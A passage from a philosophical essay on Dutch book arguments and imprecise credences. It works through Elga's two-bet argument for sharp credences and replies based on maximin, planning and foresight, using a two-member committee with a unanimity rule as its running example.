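### Agreeing on a price without agreeing on the facts

Easwaran and Stern consider in a footnote the suggestion that Paul and Mitch might not need shared credences if they had a shared plan. They answer that Paul and Mitch don't know, while planning, what choices each will face later, so the two need to settle how much possible gain would justify a given possible loss, and a credence supplies exactly this ratio. Easwaran and Stern are willing to call the agreed figures "institutional credences" and to let each man keep private ones, although they doubt that the two kinds are very different.

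Ann and Bob can stop the loss by agreeing on a price. Suppose they decide that either of them may buy tickets on H only below 45 cents and sell them only above 45 cents. The outsider would have to buy from them for more than 45 cents and sell to them for less, so he can no longer make a certain profit on H. This works even though Ann still thinks H has a 10% chance. They could also let Ann alone decide every bet on H, which would set the price at 10 cents.

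Dividing bets by subject is riskier. If one member decides all bets on rain and another decides all bets on rain and wind together, the outsider can still exploit them as he did in Pettigrew's example. To avoid this, the committee's prices must form a single set of probabilities across related events as well as within each one, though no member has to believe those probabilities.

Pettigrew himself thinks that a sure loss is weak evidence of irrationality. In the second part of *Should we agree?*, he objects that it concerns only one unlucky series of offers, and the same credences might gain enough from other offers to make up for it. He proposes to consider every decision the members might face, weighted by its likelihood. Under certain assumptions about those likelihoods, he finds that if a group's credences do not fit a single probability function, the members could raise their expected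 total payoff in every state of the world by switching to credences that do.

To check this, suppose Ann and Bob each receive one offer to buy a $1 ticket on H, at a price chosen at random between $0 and $1, and each decides alone. A person with credence p in H buys whenever the price is below p. Averaged over all possible prices, this adds p − p²/2 dollars to the purse if H happens and removes p²/2 dollars if it does not. The table gives Ann and Bob's combined results in cents.

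| Credences they act on | If H | If not H | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.10, Bob 0.80 | +57.50 | −32.50 | −23.50 | +39.50 |
| Both 0.45 | +69.75 | −20.25 | −11.25 | +51.75 |
| Both 0.10 | +19.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +15.00 |
| Both 0.80 | +96.00 | −64.00 | −48.00 | +64.00 |

If both act on 0.45, they do 12.25 cents better than they do now, whether or not H happens. So they both have a reason to compromise. But Ann would rather they both acted on her credence, and Bob would prefer his. The argument is a reason to act on a single credence, but it doesn't determine which one.

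Easwaran and Stern reach a similar conclusion about accuracy. On the usual measures, two people with different credences in a claim can always find a shared credence that makes them more accurate in total, whether the claim is true or false. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that they should average their credences. Easwaran and Stern don't commit to that, because many other compromises would also improve total accuracy.

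### How far subagents meet the two conditions

Ann and Bob share a purse, so they fully meet the condition about shared value, but few real groups do. Easwaran and Stern therefore treat both conditions as matters of degree, so a group can be under more or less pressure to be consistent.

Rabinowicz and Bovens also consider a variation on the hat game in which the bookie makes his second offer, to buy the ticket, slightly more attractive. In the equilibrium where all the players behave alike, a player who sees two matching hats now steps forward with some probability between 0 and 1. That probability is higher if the players want money for themselves than if they want it for the group. Rabinowicz and Bovens compare the selfish players to fishermen who send out so many boats that none of them makes a decent living.

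Coordination may be harder for the parts of one agent. Easwaran and Stern borrow an example from David Lewis, who believed that the main street of his town ran roughly east–west, that the railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs are inconsistent, but they did him no harm. He used his beliefs about streets to get around town and his beliefs about trains to reach other cities. Easwaran and Stern suggest that rationality may not require such separate beliefs to agree.

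Sometimes the separation does have a disadvantage. In another of Easwaran and Stern's examples, set in 1965, Julia in Berkeley is confident that a famous mathematical problem has no solution if the Fibonacci numbers have a certain property. Yuri in Leningrad is confident that they do have it. Together they have what they need to be confident of the answer, but the Cold War prevents them from talking. Easwaran and Stern call this tragic but not irrational. They say much the same about a person whose memory fails, because that person's later selves cannot learn what the earlier ones knew.

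An agent made of subagents could be in either position. If Ann and Bob can consult each other before betting but don't, they are at fault on Easwaran and Stern's account, as Paul and Mitch are. If nothing connects them, they are more like Paul and Sheldon. The outsider gets his 68 cents a pair in both cases. So even when no subagent is to blame, anyone who can change how the agent works has a reason to connect the subagents or stop them from betting separately. Easwaran and Stern similarly suggest that groups should often organize themselves so that their members can coordinate.

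### From the sure loss to a common prior

Pawitan and Lee apply the argument to a much larger group, the scientists in one field. They suggest that these scientists communicate closely and have a common interest, so the field is incoherent if they assign different probabilities to the same events. They think this might explain why scientists are reluctant to let personal opinions into the formal assessment of evidence. As Easwaran and Stern note, however, philosophers of science have argued that a field makes better progress when its members disagree, and nobody has a clear way to weigh that benefit against the harm of inconsistency.

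The most ambitious version of the argument defends the common prior assumption, which says that all rational agents would start from the same probabilities and disagree only because their evidence differs. Robert Aumann used this assumption to prove that such agents cannot knowingly "agree to disagree." The Dutch book argument for the assumption is that a bookie can make a certain profit from any group without a common prior, so a group of rational agents must have one.

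Most people's first reaction is that their neighbor's losses are not their problem. A defender of the argument can reply that neighbors sometimes depend on each other's cooperation, and that a coalition is weaker if outsiders can drain its money. This reply again assumes shared interests, so it does not apply to every pair of rational agents.

Suppose one person is certain that a coin will land heads and another is certain that it will land tails. A bookie can take $100 from the two of them however the coin lands. If you stand next to them and bet $5 at even odds that gravity will still work tomorrow, you win $5, but the three of you together are down $95. If you ever bet, and you don't choose your bets according to who is nearby, you can always end up in a group that is certain to lose money.

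The defender can reply that the other two are not rational, since each assigns zero probability to something that could easily happen. But if each gave the other side of the coin a one-in-a-million chance, the bookie could still take almost as much from every pair of bets.

Suppose a fool with unlimited money accepts any bet at any odds. Whenever a bookie bets with you, he can make the opposite bet with the fool on terms that guarantee him a profit. You and the fool then lose money as a group, even though your own bet may have been excellent. Your only possible mistake was not betting against the fool yourself.

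Changing priors to avoid such losses may also look foolish to the person changing them. By Ann's present probabilities, acting on Bob's would lead her into bad bets. That is not always so, because someone who thinks another person knows more may prefer that person's probabilities to her own. This suggests a weaker form of the assumption, that rational agents may start from different priors but would agree once they learned each other's. Ann and Bob would still disagree, because neither treats the other's opinions as evidence about H.

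The best defense of the argument starts from the missed bet against the fool. If two people disagree and are able to bet, they should already have bet with each other. A bookie who profits from their disagreement takes money they could have kept for themselves. Once they have made every trade that both of them want, he can no longer exploit their disagreement. From then on, their bets look as though they came from a common prior, a mixture of the two they started with. On this defense, the threat of a sure loss gives people a reason to trade with each other, but not to change their minds.

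This solution requires separate purses. If Ann sells Bob a ticket while they share a purse, the money goes back into that purse, and the outsider can still make his 68 cents a pair. To stop him, Ann and Bob have to change their rule for accepting bets.

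## A veto for every member: the sure gain that is refused

If Ann and Bob switch to the unanimity rule, the outsider can no longer make his 68 cents a pair. But suppose he offers to buy a ticket on H from them for 79 cents and to sell them one for 11 cents. Bob vetoes the sale because he thinks the ticket is worth 80 cents, and Ann vetoes the purchase because she thinks it is worth 10. Together, the two trades would have earned the committee 68 cents whether or not H happened.

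Elga's case for sharp credences concerns one person whose evidence is too thin to support an exact probability. He argued that no acceptable rule for choosing would stop her from making the same mistake as Ann and Bob.

### Two bets worth $5 together

An outsider offers this person two bets, one right after the other. Bet A (1a in the table of four bets) loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B (1b in the table) wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking Bet A is the same as selling 25 one-dollar tickets on H at 60 cents each, and taking Bet B is the same as buying 25 at 40 cents each, so anyone who takes both makes $5 whether or not H is true.

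Elga stipulates three things about her:

- She knows from the start that both bets are coming and what their terms are.
- Her opinion about H stays the same throughout. She gains no evidence, loses none, and does not change her mind about what her evidence means.
- She cares only about money, and every dollar is worth the same to her.

His main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this position will accept at least one of the bets. She doesn't have to accept both, since she may, like Ann, think one bet is worth more by itself. But if she refuses both, she ends up $5 worse off than if she had taken both, whether or not H is true, and she could have worked this out beforehand.

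People with a sharp credence in H always meet this requirement, because Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and Bet B at any credence above 0.4. But if someone's credence in H is imprecise, an outsider can find a pair of bets that raises the problem by picking two prices inside her range, then offering to buy tickets from her at the higher price and sell them to her at the lower.

Elga describes his argument as a variant of the diachronic Dutch book argument, but an agent who refuses both bets loses no money. She forgoes a sure gain of $5, so her mistake shows only when we compare her with someone who took both bets.

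An outsider who offers both bets is giving money away, so no bookie would do it on purpose. But the offers could come from two different people. One might think a ticket on H is worth 65 cents and offer to buy it for 60, while another thinks it is worth 35 and offers to sell it for 40. Both expect to profit, and anyone who buys from the second and sells to the first makes 20 cents a ticket for certain, a trade known as arbitrage.

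Elga finds it implausible that a perfectly rational person could refuse both bets, but says he has "no additional arguments" against someone who insists on it. He can only ask readers to picture such a person clearly and agree that something has gone wrong. Several critics disagree. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, consider his assumptions too strong, and Chandler holds that Elga never motivated the principle he needs.

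### Rules that allow both refusals

Elga says that if imprecise credences can be rational, their defenders must explain how a person with such credences should choose. He spends the rest of the argument looking for such an explanation.

One candidate rule allows a person to choose an option only if it is best by every probability function in her set. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, calls this rule "demanding" and points out that it often leaves her with no permissible option. With a range from 10% to 80%, neither taking nor refusing Bet A is best by every function, so the rule allows neither.

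A permissive rule allows an option if it is best by at least one function. Someone with that range may refuse Bet A, because refusing is best if H has a probability of 0.8, and Bet B, because refusing is best if H has a probability of 0.1. So the rule lets her refuse both, although no single probability would justify doing so.

Ann and Bob are worse off than this person. A permissive rule allows her to refuse both bets, but also to accept them. Under the unanimity rule, refusal is the default whenever the members disagree, so the committee will always refuse both bets.

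Elga counts the rules of Isaac Levi, Peter Walley, the statistician I. J. Good and several others as permissive. He originally included rules that choose the option with the highest minimum expected value, but has since withdrawn that charge. Of these authors, he credits Levi with facing the problem directly. On Elga's reading, Levi accepts the double refusal because he thinks that allowing imprecise credences at all makes it unavoidable, and that forbidding it would make our judgments of probability too rigid over time.

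The sentence Elga quotes for this comes from a discussion of a different problem. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, considers an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person chooses first between $100 if a ball drawn from it is red and $100 if it is black, then between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Suppose she picks red the first time and black or yellow the second. Her first choice makes sense only if the probability of black is at most 1/3, and her second only if it is at least 1/3. Unless she thinks it is exactly 1/3, a believer in sharp credences will say that one of her choices was wrong. Levi replies that she has "not the slightest obligation" to use the same probabilities in both, but he is talking about two hypothetical choices that she considers separately. If she were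 offered both together, he says, she would face a single problem with four options, and his theory would treat it differently.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, discusses a pair of bets much closer to A and B. One wins $55 if H is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $10. Someone whose probabilities for H range from 0 to 1 may refuse either bet when it is the only one available. Walley had worried that such a person might refuse each in turn and end up with nothing. Levi argues that if she expects both choices, she should consider them together and take both bets, and if she does not expect the second when she makes the first, she has nothing to worry about.

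Elga's person expects both choices, so on this account she should take the $5. Levi allows someone who treats the choices as separate to refuse both, but at least in this later paper, he does not defend refusing both when the person knows in advance that both are coming.

Levi is also stricter than Walley about a single choice among three options. Suppose the person can take at most one of the two bets. Whatever the probability of H, one of the bets is worth at least $5, so Levi forbids her to refuse both. Walley's rule excludes an option only if a single alternative is better according to every probability function. Neither bet meets that condition, so his rule lets her refuse both.

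The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld accepts the double refusal more readily. Elga quotes his 1984 remark about General George Marshall, who supposedly defined a coward as someone who would refuse both a bet on an event at odds of 1:2 and a bet against it at the same odds. A dollar staked at those odds wins two, so betting a dollar each way guarantees a profit of a dollar. Seidenfeld could not say whether refusing both was cowardice, but he was sure that "cowards may be rational."

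His later work with Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane distinguishes a choice made all at once from the same choice made in steps, but it does not rule out refusing both bets in steps. Elga notes, however, that Seidenfeld's theory lets people break ties with a "security rule," based on how badly each option could turn out, and that some of these rules would oblige a person to accept at least one of the bets.

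### Betting at the midpoint

A strict rule selects one number from the range, and the person bets by it. Under the midpoint rule, someone whose range for H is 10% to 80% bets as though her credence were 45%, and she accepts both Bet A and Bet B.

Elga objects that the midpoint rule gives up the reason for having a range. People adopted imprecise credences because it seemed wrong that anyone who had seen a jellyfish and two tubes of toothpaste drawn from a bag should have to be exactly 45% confident that the next object would be toothpaste. The rule requires someone with that evidence to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and Elga argues that this is just as suspicious as requiring an exact credence. Roberts makes the related point that if a person's credences show in how she is disposed to act, it is hard to say how following a strict rule differs from having a sharp credence.

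*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) describes another defect in the midpoint rule. Elga had written that strict rules make people bet exactly as if they had sharp credences. He credits Sarah Moss with finding a case in which someone who follows the midpoint rule bets in a way that no rational person with sharp credences would.

The three members who are each certain of a different state are a simple example. Their probabilities for each state range from 0 to 1, so every midpoint is one half. A committee that bets by midpoints will pay 45 cents for a ticket on each state, spending $1.35 on three tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar. This cannot happen with only two members, because the midpoint between two probability functions is their average, which also obeys the rules of probability.

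The midpoint rule therefore works for Ann and Bob, and Elga's main objection to it does not apply to them. If they settle on 45 cents, that price is a compromise between two exact opinions, not a figure the evidence is supposed to require.

### Three rules that look beyond the single bet

A defender of imprecise credences therefore needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves a person free to take or refuse Bet B when it is offered alone. Elga can think of only three kinds of rule that do this.

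On the first view, acting narrows a person's beliefs. If a set of functions represents her beliefs, she drops each function on which her act was not permissible. When she refuses Bet A, her range for H shrinks from 10–80% to 60–80%, and she will then accept Bet B.

The trouble is that her opinion changes although her evidence has not. Suppose her range of probabilities for rain is wide enough that she may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. If she puts on the poncho, she becomes confident that it will rain, and if she puts on the jacket, that it won't. She has learned only what she is wearing, and she knows that her clothes don't affect the weather and that she has no hidden talent for sensing rain.

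The second proposal does not change her beliefs. When she refuses Bet A, she plans to accept Bet B, and she does so when it is offered. Tom Dougherty had described this idea to Elga without endorsing it.

Elga answers with an example about Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. The outsider offers her Bet B in two situations. In one, she has just refused Bet A, and in the other, nobody has ever mentioned Bet A to her. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both. If she accepts, she wins $15 or loses $10 on the same conditions, and if she refuses, she keeps what she has. The two choices are alike in every respect she cares about, so he concludes that rationality cannot demand different things of her. The planning proposal does, since it requires her to accept Bet B only if she has refused Bet A.

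Someone might reply that refusing Bet B would break Sally's plan in one situation and not in the other. If Sally minds breaking her plans, because it makes her feel guilty or takes effort, then she does not care only about money, and the reply has changed the example. If she doesn't mind, it is hard to see why breaking a plan should count against her. Elga says that a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

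Some philosophers think that rational people should stick to their plans even when doing so no longer serves their desires at the time. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that people who can do this sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who cannot. Elga does not try to answer them in detail, but he is convinced by Michael Bratman's objection, which adapts a complaint against moral theories that tell people to follow a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

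The third proposal, which Elga adapted from ideas of Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, judges sequences of acts as well as single acts. Refusing Bet A is rational, and so is refusing Bet B, but refusing both in sequence is not. Refusing Bet B is therefore a rational act in both of Sally's situations. But a perfectly rational person must also avoid irrational sequences, and refusing Bet B completes one only if Sally has already refused Bet A. So the two situations again place different demands on her.

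The published article swaps the words "first" and "second" in this passage, so Sally appears to go wrong by refusing the only bet she was ever offered. The errata correct this mistake but not the same one in the discussion of plans, at the top of the previous page.

Elga's two principles exclude more rules than the ones he surveys. Suppose Sally may refuse Bet A, and may refuse Bet B when it is offered alone. If refusing Bet A does not change what she may do about Bet B, she may refuse both, contrary to the main premise. So at least one of the bets must be compulsory. The same reasoning works for any two prices, so she must either buy at the lower one or sell at the higher one. To do this without sometimes buying high and selling low, she must have one exact price, buying below it and selling above it. Any rule that satisfies both principles is therefore a strict rule, at least for bets on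 H.

This argument assumes that knowing Bet B is coming doesn't affect whether Sally may refuse Bet A. Someone who looks ahead may reject that assumption. It is false under the rule about minimum expected value, so the argument doesn't apply to that rule.

### The same argument against two people

Ann and Bob could meet every condition that Elga stipulates for his imagined person. Both can know which bets are coming, neither changes their opinion about H, and a dollar in the shared purse is worth the same to each of them. The table shows what they expect from the four ways the committee could respond to the two bets.

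| The committee's response | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Bet A only | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Accept both | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |
| Accept Bet B only | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |

The main premise is easier to justify for the committee than for one person, where it relies on a shared intuition about what perfect rationality requires. For the committee, we can ask the members what they prefer. Ann and Bob would each rather accept both bets than refuse both, so the committee is wasting money by the standards of everyone in it.

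Elga's conclusion does not carry over to the committee. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has sharp credences, but Ann and Bob already have them, and either one, betting alone, would have accepted one of the bets. On his view, both could be perfectly rational, because requiring sharp credences does not mean that a body of evidence permits only one credence, though he suspects that combining sharpness with this permissiveness may have its own difficulties. If neither member has made a mistake, they miss the sure gain because of the rule they use to combine their opinions. Elga also limits his conclusion to perfectly rational agents and grants that his argument poses no problem for theories about how less than ideal agents should act.

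When the functions belong to members of a committee, narrowing could be a change in who decides. Bob blocks Bet A. By Ann's probabilities that was a mistake, so she drops out, and Bob alone decides on Bet B and accepts it. Narrowing was odd as a change of belief, because putting on a poncho is no evidence of rain. That objection does not apply here, because nobody's opinion about H has changed.

But this arrangement does not win the committee its $5. The committee ends up with only Bet B, which Ann thinks is $7.50 worse than doing nothing. One person whose range covers everything from 10% to 80% could accept both bets. Accepting Bet A would narrow her range to 10–60%, and the probabilities between 40% and 60% would still allow her to accept Bet B. No one on the committee holds a probability in that range. The order of the bets also matters far too much, because whoever arranges the offers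 decides whether Ann or Bob is in charge. If the outsider offers Bet B first, Ann blocks it, Bob drops out, and Ann accepts Bet A.

Sally's case applies to each member separately. After Bob has blocked Bet A, Bet B is worth −$7.50 to Ann, just as it would be if nobody had offered Bet A, so she has no more reason to lift her veto than Sally has to change her answer. A plan made with Bob could give her a reason, however, because if she broke her promise, he could make her pay a penalty or stop cooperating with her. Elga would say that this changes the example, since Ann's choice now has different consequences. That would be a fair objection in Sally's case, because she answers only to herself, but committees ordinarily get things done through agreements that members can enforce on each other.

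Ann and Bob would need a different plan from the one in Elga's second proposal, where Sally was supposed to refuse Bet A and resolve to accept Bet B. Once Ann and Bob have refused Bet A, they can't both favor accepting Bet B. The plan they both prefer to doing nothing is to accept both bets, and they have to agree on it before Bob casts his first veto.

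## Replies: looking ahead, keeping to plans and making agreements

Under the unanimity rule, Ann and Bob's committee judges Bet A without considering Bet B. Elga's imprecise believer knows from the start that she will be offered Bet B, and several philosophers have replied to Elga that she can use that knowledge. If she can predict what she will do about Bet B, she may have a good reason to take Bet A. The same reply fails for Ann and Bob, because Ann can veto the second bet after Bob has approved the first.

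### Judging each option by its worst expected value

A person who follows the maximin rule calculates each option's expected value under every probability function in her set, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If her range for H is 10% to 80%, the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A, at 80%, and −$7.50 for Bet B, at 10%. She would refuse either bet if an outsider offered it alone.

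When she knows that both are coming, she can use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Mahtani does this for the same range and gets these lowest expected values:

| | If she then takes Bet B | If she then refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| She has taken Bet A | +$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| She has refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will take Bet B if she has taken Bet A, and refuse it otherwise. Her first choice is therefore between a sure gain of $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

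Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made this argument against Elga in 2012, and Teddy Seidenfeld had already made closely related points to him by email. Elga accepted the argument in his errata and withdrew his charge against maximin. Sally's case doesn't count against maximin either. Under maximin, Sally should refuse Bet B whether she has refused Bet A or has never heard of it. She treats Bet B differently only when she already holds Bet A, and then it is a different choice, because taking Bet B removes the risk she took on with Bet A.

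Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that this works for any range. Let *a* be the lowest credence in H in the range. If *a* is above 0.4, Bet B has a positive expected value by every function, so she would take it after refusing Bet A. If *a* is 0.4 or less, the worst expected value of refusing Bet A is at most zero. The worst expected value of taking Bet A is at least $5, because she can always add Bet B, so she takes Bet A. She therefore takes at least one bet in either case.

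The proof needs more assumptions than Elga stated. The person must know her own beliefs, be certain that her opinion of H will not change, and be certain that she will choose rationally the second time. She must also remember her first choice and be certain in advance that she will remember it. Chandler thinks Elga gave no reason to demand that someone accept a bet when these conditions fail.

Chandler leaves open whether the optimistic counterpart of maximin, which judges each option by its highest expected value, also passes the test. It does. A person who follows this rule would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A only if none of her probability functions put H above 40%. But in that case taking Bet A would be worth at least $5 and refusing it would leave her with nothing, so she would take Bet A. She therefore never refuses both bets. If her probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%, she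 takes Bet A, which looks worth $12.50 at best, and then refuses Bet B.

### What maximin costs

Elga's errata also mention a drawback of maximin, which he credits to Seidenfeld. Maximin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed and covered, and she can take a bet that wins her $10 on heads and loses her $8 on tails. The bet is worth $1 by every function in her set, so she wants it. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether H is true offers to tell her, for free, whether the two "match", meaning heads with H or tails with not-H.

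If the friend says that they match, heads becomes as likely as H, so the probability of heads runs from 10% to 80%. The bet's worst expected value is then −$6.20, and she refuses it. If the friend says that they don't match, the probability of heads runs from 20% to 90%, the worst expected value is −$4.40, and she refuses again. She can see in advance that she will refuse the bet whatever the friend says, so listening is worth nothing to her. Since she values not listening at $1, she would pay 50 cents to keep the friend quiet.

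Ann and Bob would do the same under the unanimity rule. Both approve the bet before the friend speaks. If the friend says that the coin and H match, Ann thinks heads has a 10% chance and vetoes the bet. If the friend says that they don't, Bob thinks heads has a 20% chance and vetoes it. Yet either of them would want to hear the friend if betting alone. Ann would take the bet only after hearing that they don't match, which raises its value to her from $1 to $4.10. Bob would take it only after hearing that they do, which raises its value to him to $3.20. A committee with vetoes can therefore have a reason to avoid information even when none of its members would have one alone.

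Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, makes the deeper objection that maximin ranks every option against every other. Many people adopted imprecise credences so that a rational person could suspend judgment and leave some options unranked, and using maximin defeats much of that purpose.

### Rules that leave the second choice open

A permissive rule, which allows any option that is best according to at least one function, avoids that complaint. But Mahtani points out that foresight is little help to someone who follows such a rule. Whatever she has done about Bet A, the rule allows her either to take or to refuse Bet B, so she cannot predict which she will do just from knowing that she is rational.

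Chandler shows that she can still end up refusing both bets. His example has just two functions, the first giving H a probability of 1 and the second giving it a probability of 0. The person thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse Bet B, whatever she does first. On the first function, taking Bet A is worth half of $5 plus half of −$10, or −$2.50, while refusing it is worth half of $15 plus half of $0, or $7.50. So she may refuse Bet A, and she may then refuse Bet B on the basis of the second function. (Chandler's own arithmetic uses the second function, on which taking Bet A is better, but his conclusion holds if we use the first instead.) Walley's rule allows every choice that this rule allows, so it also fails to stop her from refusing both.

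Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, tries to repair the permissive approach. Under his rule, a person judges sequences of choices from now on and ignores her past choices. A sequence is acceptable if it is best according to at least one of her credence functions. If any option guarantees an acceptable sequence whatever she later chooses, she must choose an option that does.

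In Elga's case, a person who takes Bet A ends up with either Bet A alone or both bets, and both results are acceptable. If she refuses Bet A, she may go on to refuse Bet B, so the rule requires her to take Bet A. If she refuses it by mistake, the rule treats Bet B like a bet offered alone, which she may refuse. Sally therefore faces the same requirements in both of her situations. The rule also leaves a single bet optional, so it meets all of Elga's demands. But the order of the offers matters, because if Bet B came first, she would have to take Bet B.

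Sud proves that the rule never leads to an unacceptable sequence when someone faces a series of two-way choices between bets on one proposition. He then describes a game show in which it is hard to see how looking ahead could help. A contestant opens one of three doors and then one of three more. Door 1 holds $9 if H is true and $5 if it is false, Door 2 holds $5 or $10 respectively, and Door 3 holds $8 or $7. In the second round, Door 4 adds $4 if H is true and subtracts $4 if it is false, Door 5 does the reverse, and Door 6 adds $2 either way. The table gives the total winnings, with the amount if H is true first.

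| | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

The contestant's range for H runs from 0 to 1, so each of the three doors in the second round is best according to at least one of his probability functions. Whichever door he opens first, he may therefore follow it with one that leaves him worse off than a different pair of doors would have. After Door 1 he may open Door 5, and he would have done better with Doors 2 and 6, whether or not H is true. After Door 2 he may open Door 4, and he would have done better with Doors 1 and 6. After Door 3 he may open Door 5, and he would have done better with Doors 2 and 6.

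Sud credits Bradley with a simpler puzzle of this kind. Someone has two bets she cannot rank. She must add a small bonus to one, and later choose which to keep. Whichever one she improves, she may later keep the other and so miss a free bonus. Sud concludes that his rule works only in a limited range of cases, and that harder puzzles restore the force of Elga's argument.

### Two draws from an urn

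Bradley attacks Sud's rule from the other side, for forbidding too much. His example uses an urn much like the one Levi discussed, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a marble, put it back, and draw again. Before either draw, a person makes two choices in quick succession:

- a prize if the first marble is red, or the same prize if it is blue;
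- a prize if the second marble is not blue, or the same prize if it is not red.

Many people choose red and then not-red, because they know the chances are exactly one third and two thirds. Bradley grants that the experimental evidence on how many people do this is mixed. But many defenders of imprecise credences consider the pattern reasonable, and some cite it as a reason for having imprecise credences.

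Maximin requires this pattern. Sud's rule allows it only as a tie, because a single function supports both choices only if it puts the chance of blue at exactly one third, as with Levi's urn. Bradley argues that such a tie cannot explain the pattern, because people would still choose red if the prize for blue were slightly larger. He makes the same objection to the theories of Sarah Moss and Susanna Rinard, which also require one function to support a whole sequence of choices. That requirement stops people from refusing both of Elga's bets, so its defenders can't simply drop it.

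It may matter, however, that taking both of Elga's bets is better than refusing both by every function, while no single alternative to the urn choices is better by every function. Choosing red and then not-red has an expected total of one prize by every function. Choosing blue and then not-red, or red and then not-blue, has an expected total between two thirds of a prize and four thirds, depending on the function. Someone could therefore condemn refusing both bets and still defend the urn choices, as maximin does. Bradley notes another difference, that Elga's bets both depend on one event while the urn involves two separate draws.

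### Ann and Bob look ahead

Ann and Bob do not gain the $5 through foresight, even though their credences are the two ends of the range in the maximin example. Suppose each knows the other's credences and both know the two bets are coming. We can again begin with Bet B.

If they have already taken Bet A, taking Bet B would leave them with a certain $5. Bob would welcome this, because he thinks Bet A alone is worth −$5. But Ann thinks Bet A alone is worth $12.50, so she expects to lose $7.50 by adding Bet B and vetoes it. If they have refused Bet A, she also vetoes Bet B, because she thinks it is worth −$7.50.

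Bob can predict this. If he approves Bet A, the committee will end up with Bet A alone, and he would rather have nothing. So he vetoes Bet A, Ann vetoes Bet B, and they miss the $5. If the outsider offers Bet B first, Ann can predict that Bob will veto Bet A, so she vetoes Bet B.

Neither has made a mistake about the other, so better forecasts would not help them. Both would still prefer the certain $5 to nothing.

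Once the imprecise person who follows maximin holds Bet A, she compares a worst expected value of −$5 for keeping it alone with a certain $5 for adding Bet B. The −$5 is Bob's figure, and it is enough to make her take Bet B and get the money. The committee, however, keeps Bet A alone if its members disagree. Bob can veto new bets, but he can't change this default without Ann's consent.

Ann and Bob could adopt maximin as their voting rule, scoring each option by the lower of their two expected values. They would then take both bets. But Ann would have to accept the result of the second vote, even though she would rather use her veto.

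Sud considers twins whose interests match completely. Annie decides on Bet A and Anjali decides on Bet B, and both have the same imprecise credence in H. Annie wins or loses the money on both bets, and Anjali wants only for Annie to have as much as possible. Sud's rule allows Annie to refuse Bet A because she will not make the second choice, and he sees no intuitive reason to insist that the twins take at least one bet. Easwaran and Stern's account suggests that there is a reason, at least if the twins can talk, because they share an interest and fail to coordinate if they refuse both bets.

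A shared plan would be enough for the twins. If they agree to take both bets, Anjali never has a decisive reason to back out, because taking Bet B once Annie holds Bet A is better according to some of Anjali's probability functions. Ann has only one probability function, and backing out is better according to it, so she and Bob need a way to enforce their plan.

### Changing one's mind

Bradley and Steele argue that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without meeting all of Elga's assumptions. As Bradley later summarizes their view, a theory of choice may permit a sure loss but must not require one. They count missing the certain $5 as such a loss. A permissive rule meets this standard because it lets a person take both bets as well as refuse both.

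Bradley supports the lower standard by comparing states of knowledge. Someone who knows the facts can choose whatever will actually pay most. Someone who knows only the chances can do no better than maximize expected value. He suggests that we may have to expect even less of someone who doesn't know the chances either. This is a good reason to be lenient about bets whose value depends on H, but a weaker one in Elga's example, because a person needs no opinion about H to see that taking both bets, which are worth $5 together, is better than taking neither.

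The unanimity rule fails even the lower standard. Given Ann and Bob's credences, the rule requires their committee to refuse both bets, rather than merely permitting it to, and foresight does not change this. To pass Bradley and Steele's test, the committee would need a procedure that at least allowed it to get the $5, such as a vote on the two bets together.

Moss offers a different defense, in which a person with imprecise credences identifies with one function in her set at a time and acts on it. As long as she stays with the same function, she will take at least one of Elga's bets, just as someone with a sharp credence would. She may switch to another function, but this is rare, and she can't do it systematically to suit each choice. If she really changes her mind between the bets, Moss thinks she may rationally refuse both. Signs of a real change include a long delay and evidence of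 mental effort. Mahtani accepts this, but notes that we can remove such signs from the example by offering the bets close together, on a claim hardly worth agonizing over.

For a committee, identifying with one function could mean putting one member in charge. If Ann decides both bets, the committee takes Bet A alone, and if Bob does, it takes Bet B alone. Changing who is in charge between bets causes problems. If Bob decides on Bet A and Ann on Bet B, the committee refuses both. If Ann decides on the first bet of the losing pair in the table of four bets and Bob on the second, she takes 2a, he takes 2b, and the committee loses $5 for certain. To follow Moss, a committee must remember who decided earlier bets on H and keep that person in charge of later ones.

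### When a person cannot predict herself

Mahtani objects to the maximin reply because it assumes that a person with imprecise credences can predict her own choices. Suppose someone briefly shows you a large jar of sweets and will give you the jar if you correctly say whether it holds at least 150. You may have to guess, and a coin toss or a passing feeling could decide your answer. Mahtani thinks betting with an imprecise credence is typically like this. A person whose credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80% will reliably buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains when it is priced at 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents, but at 45 cents she might do either.

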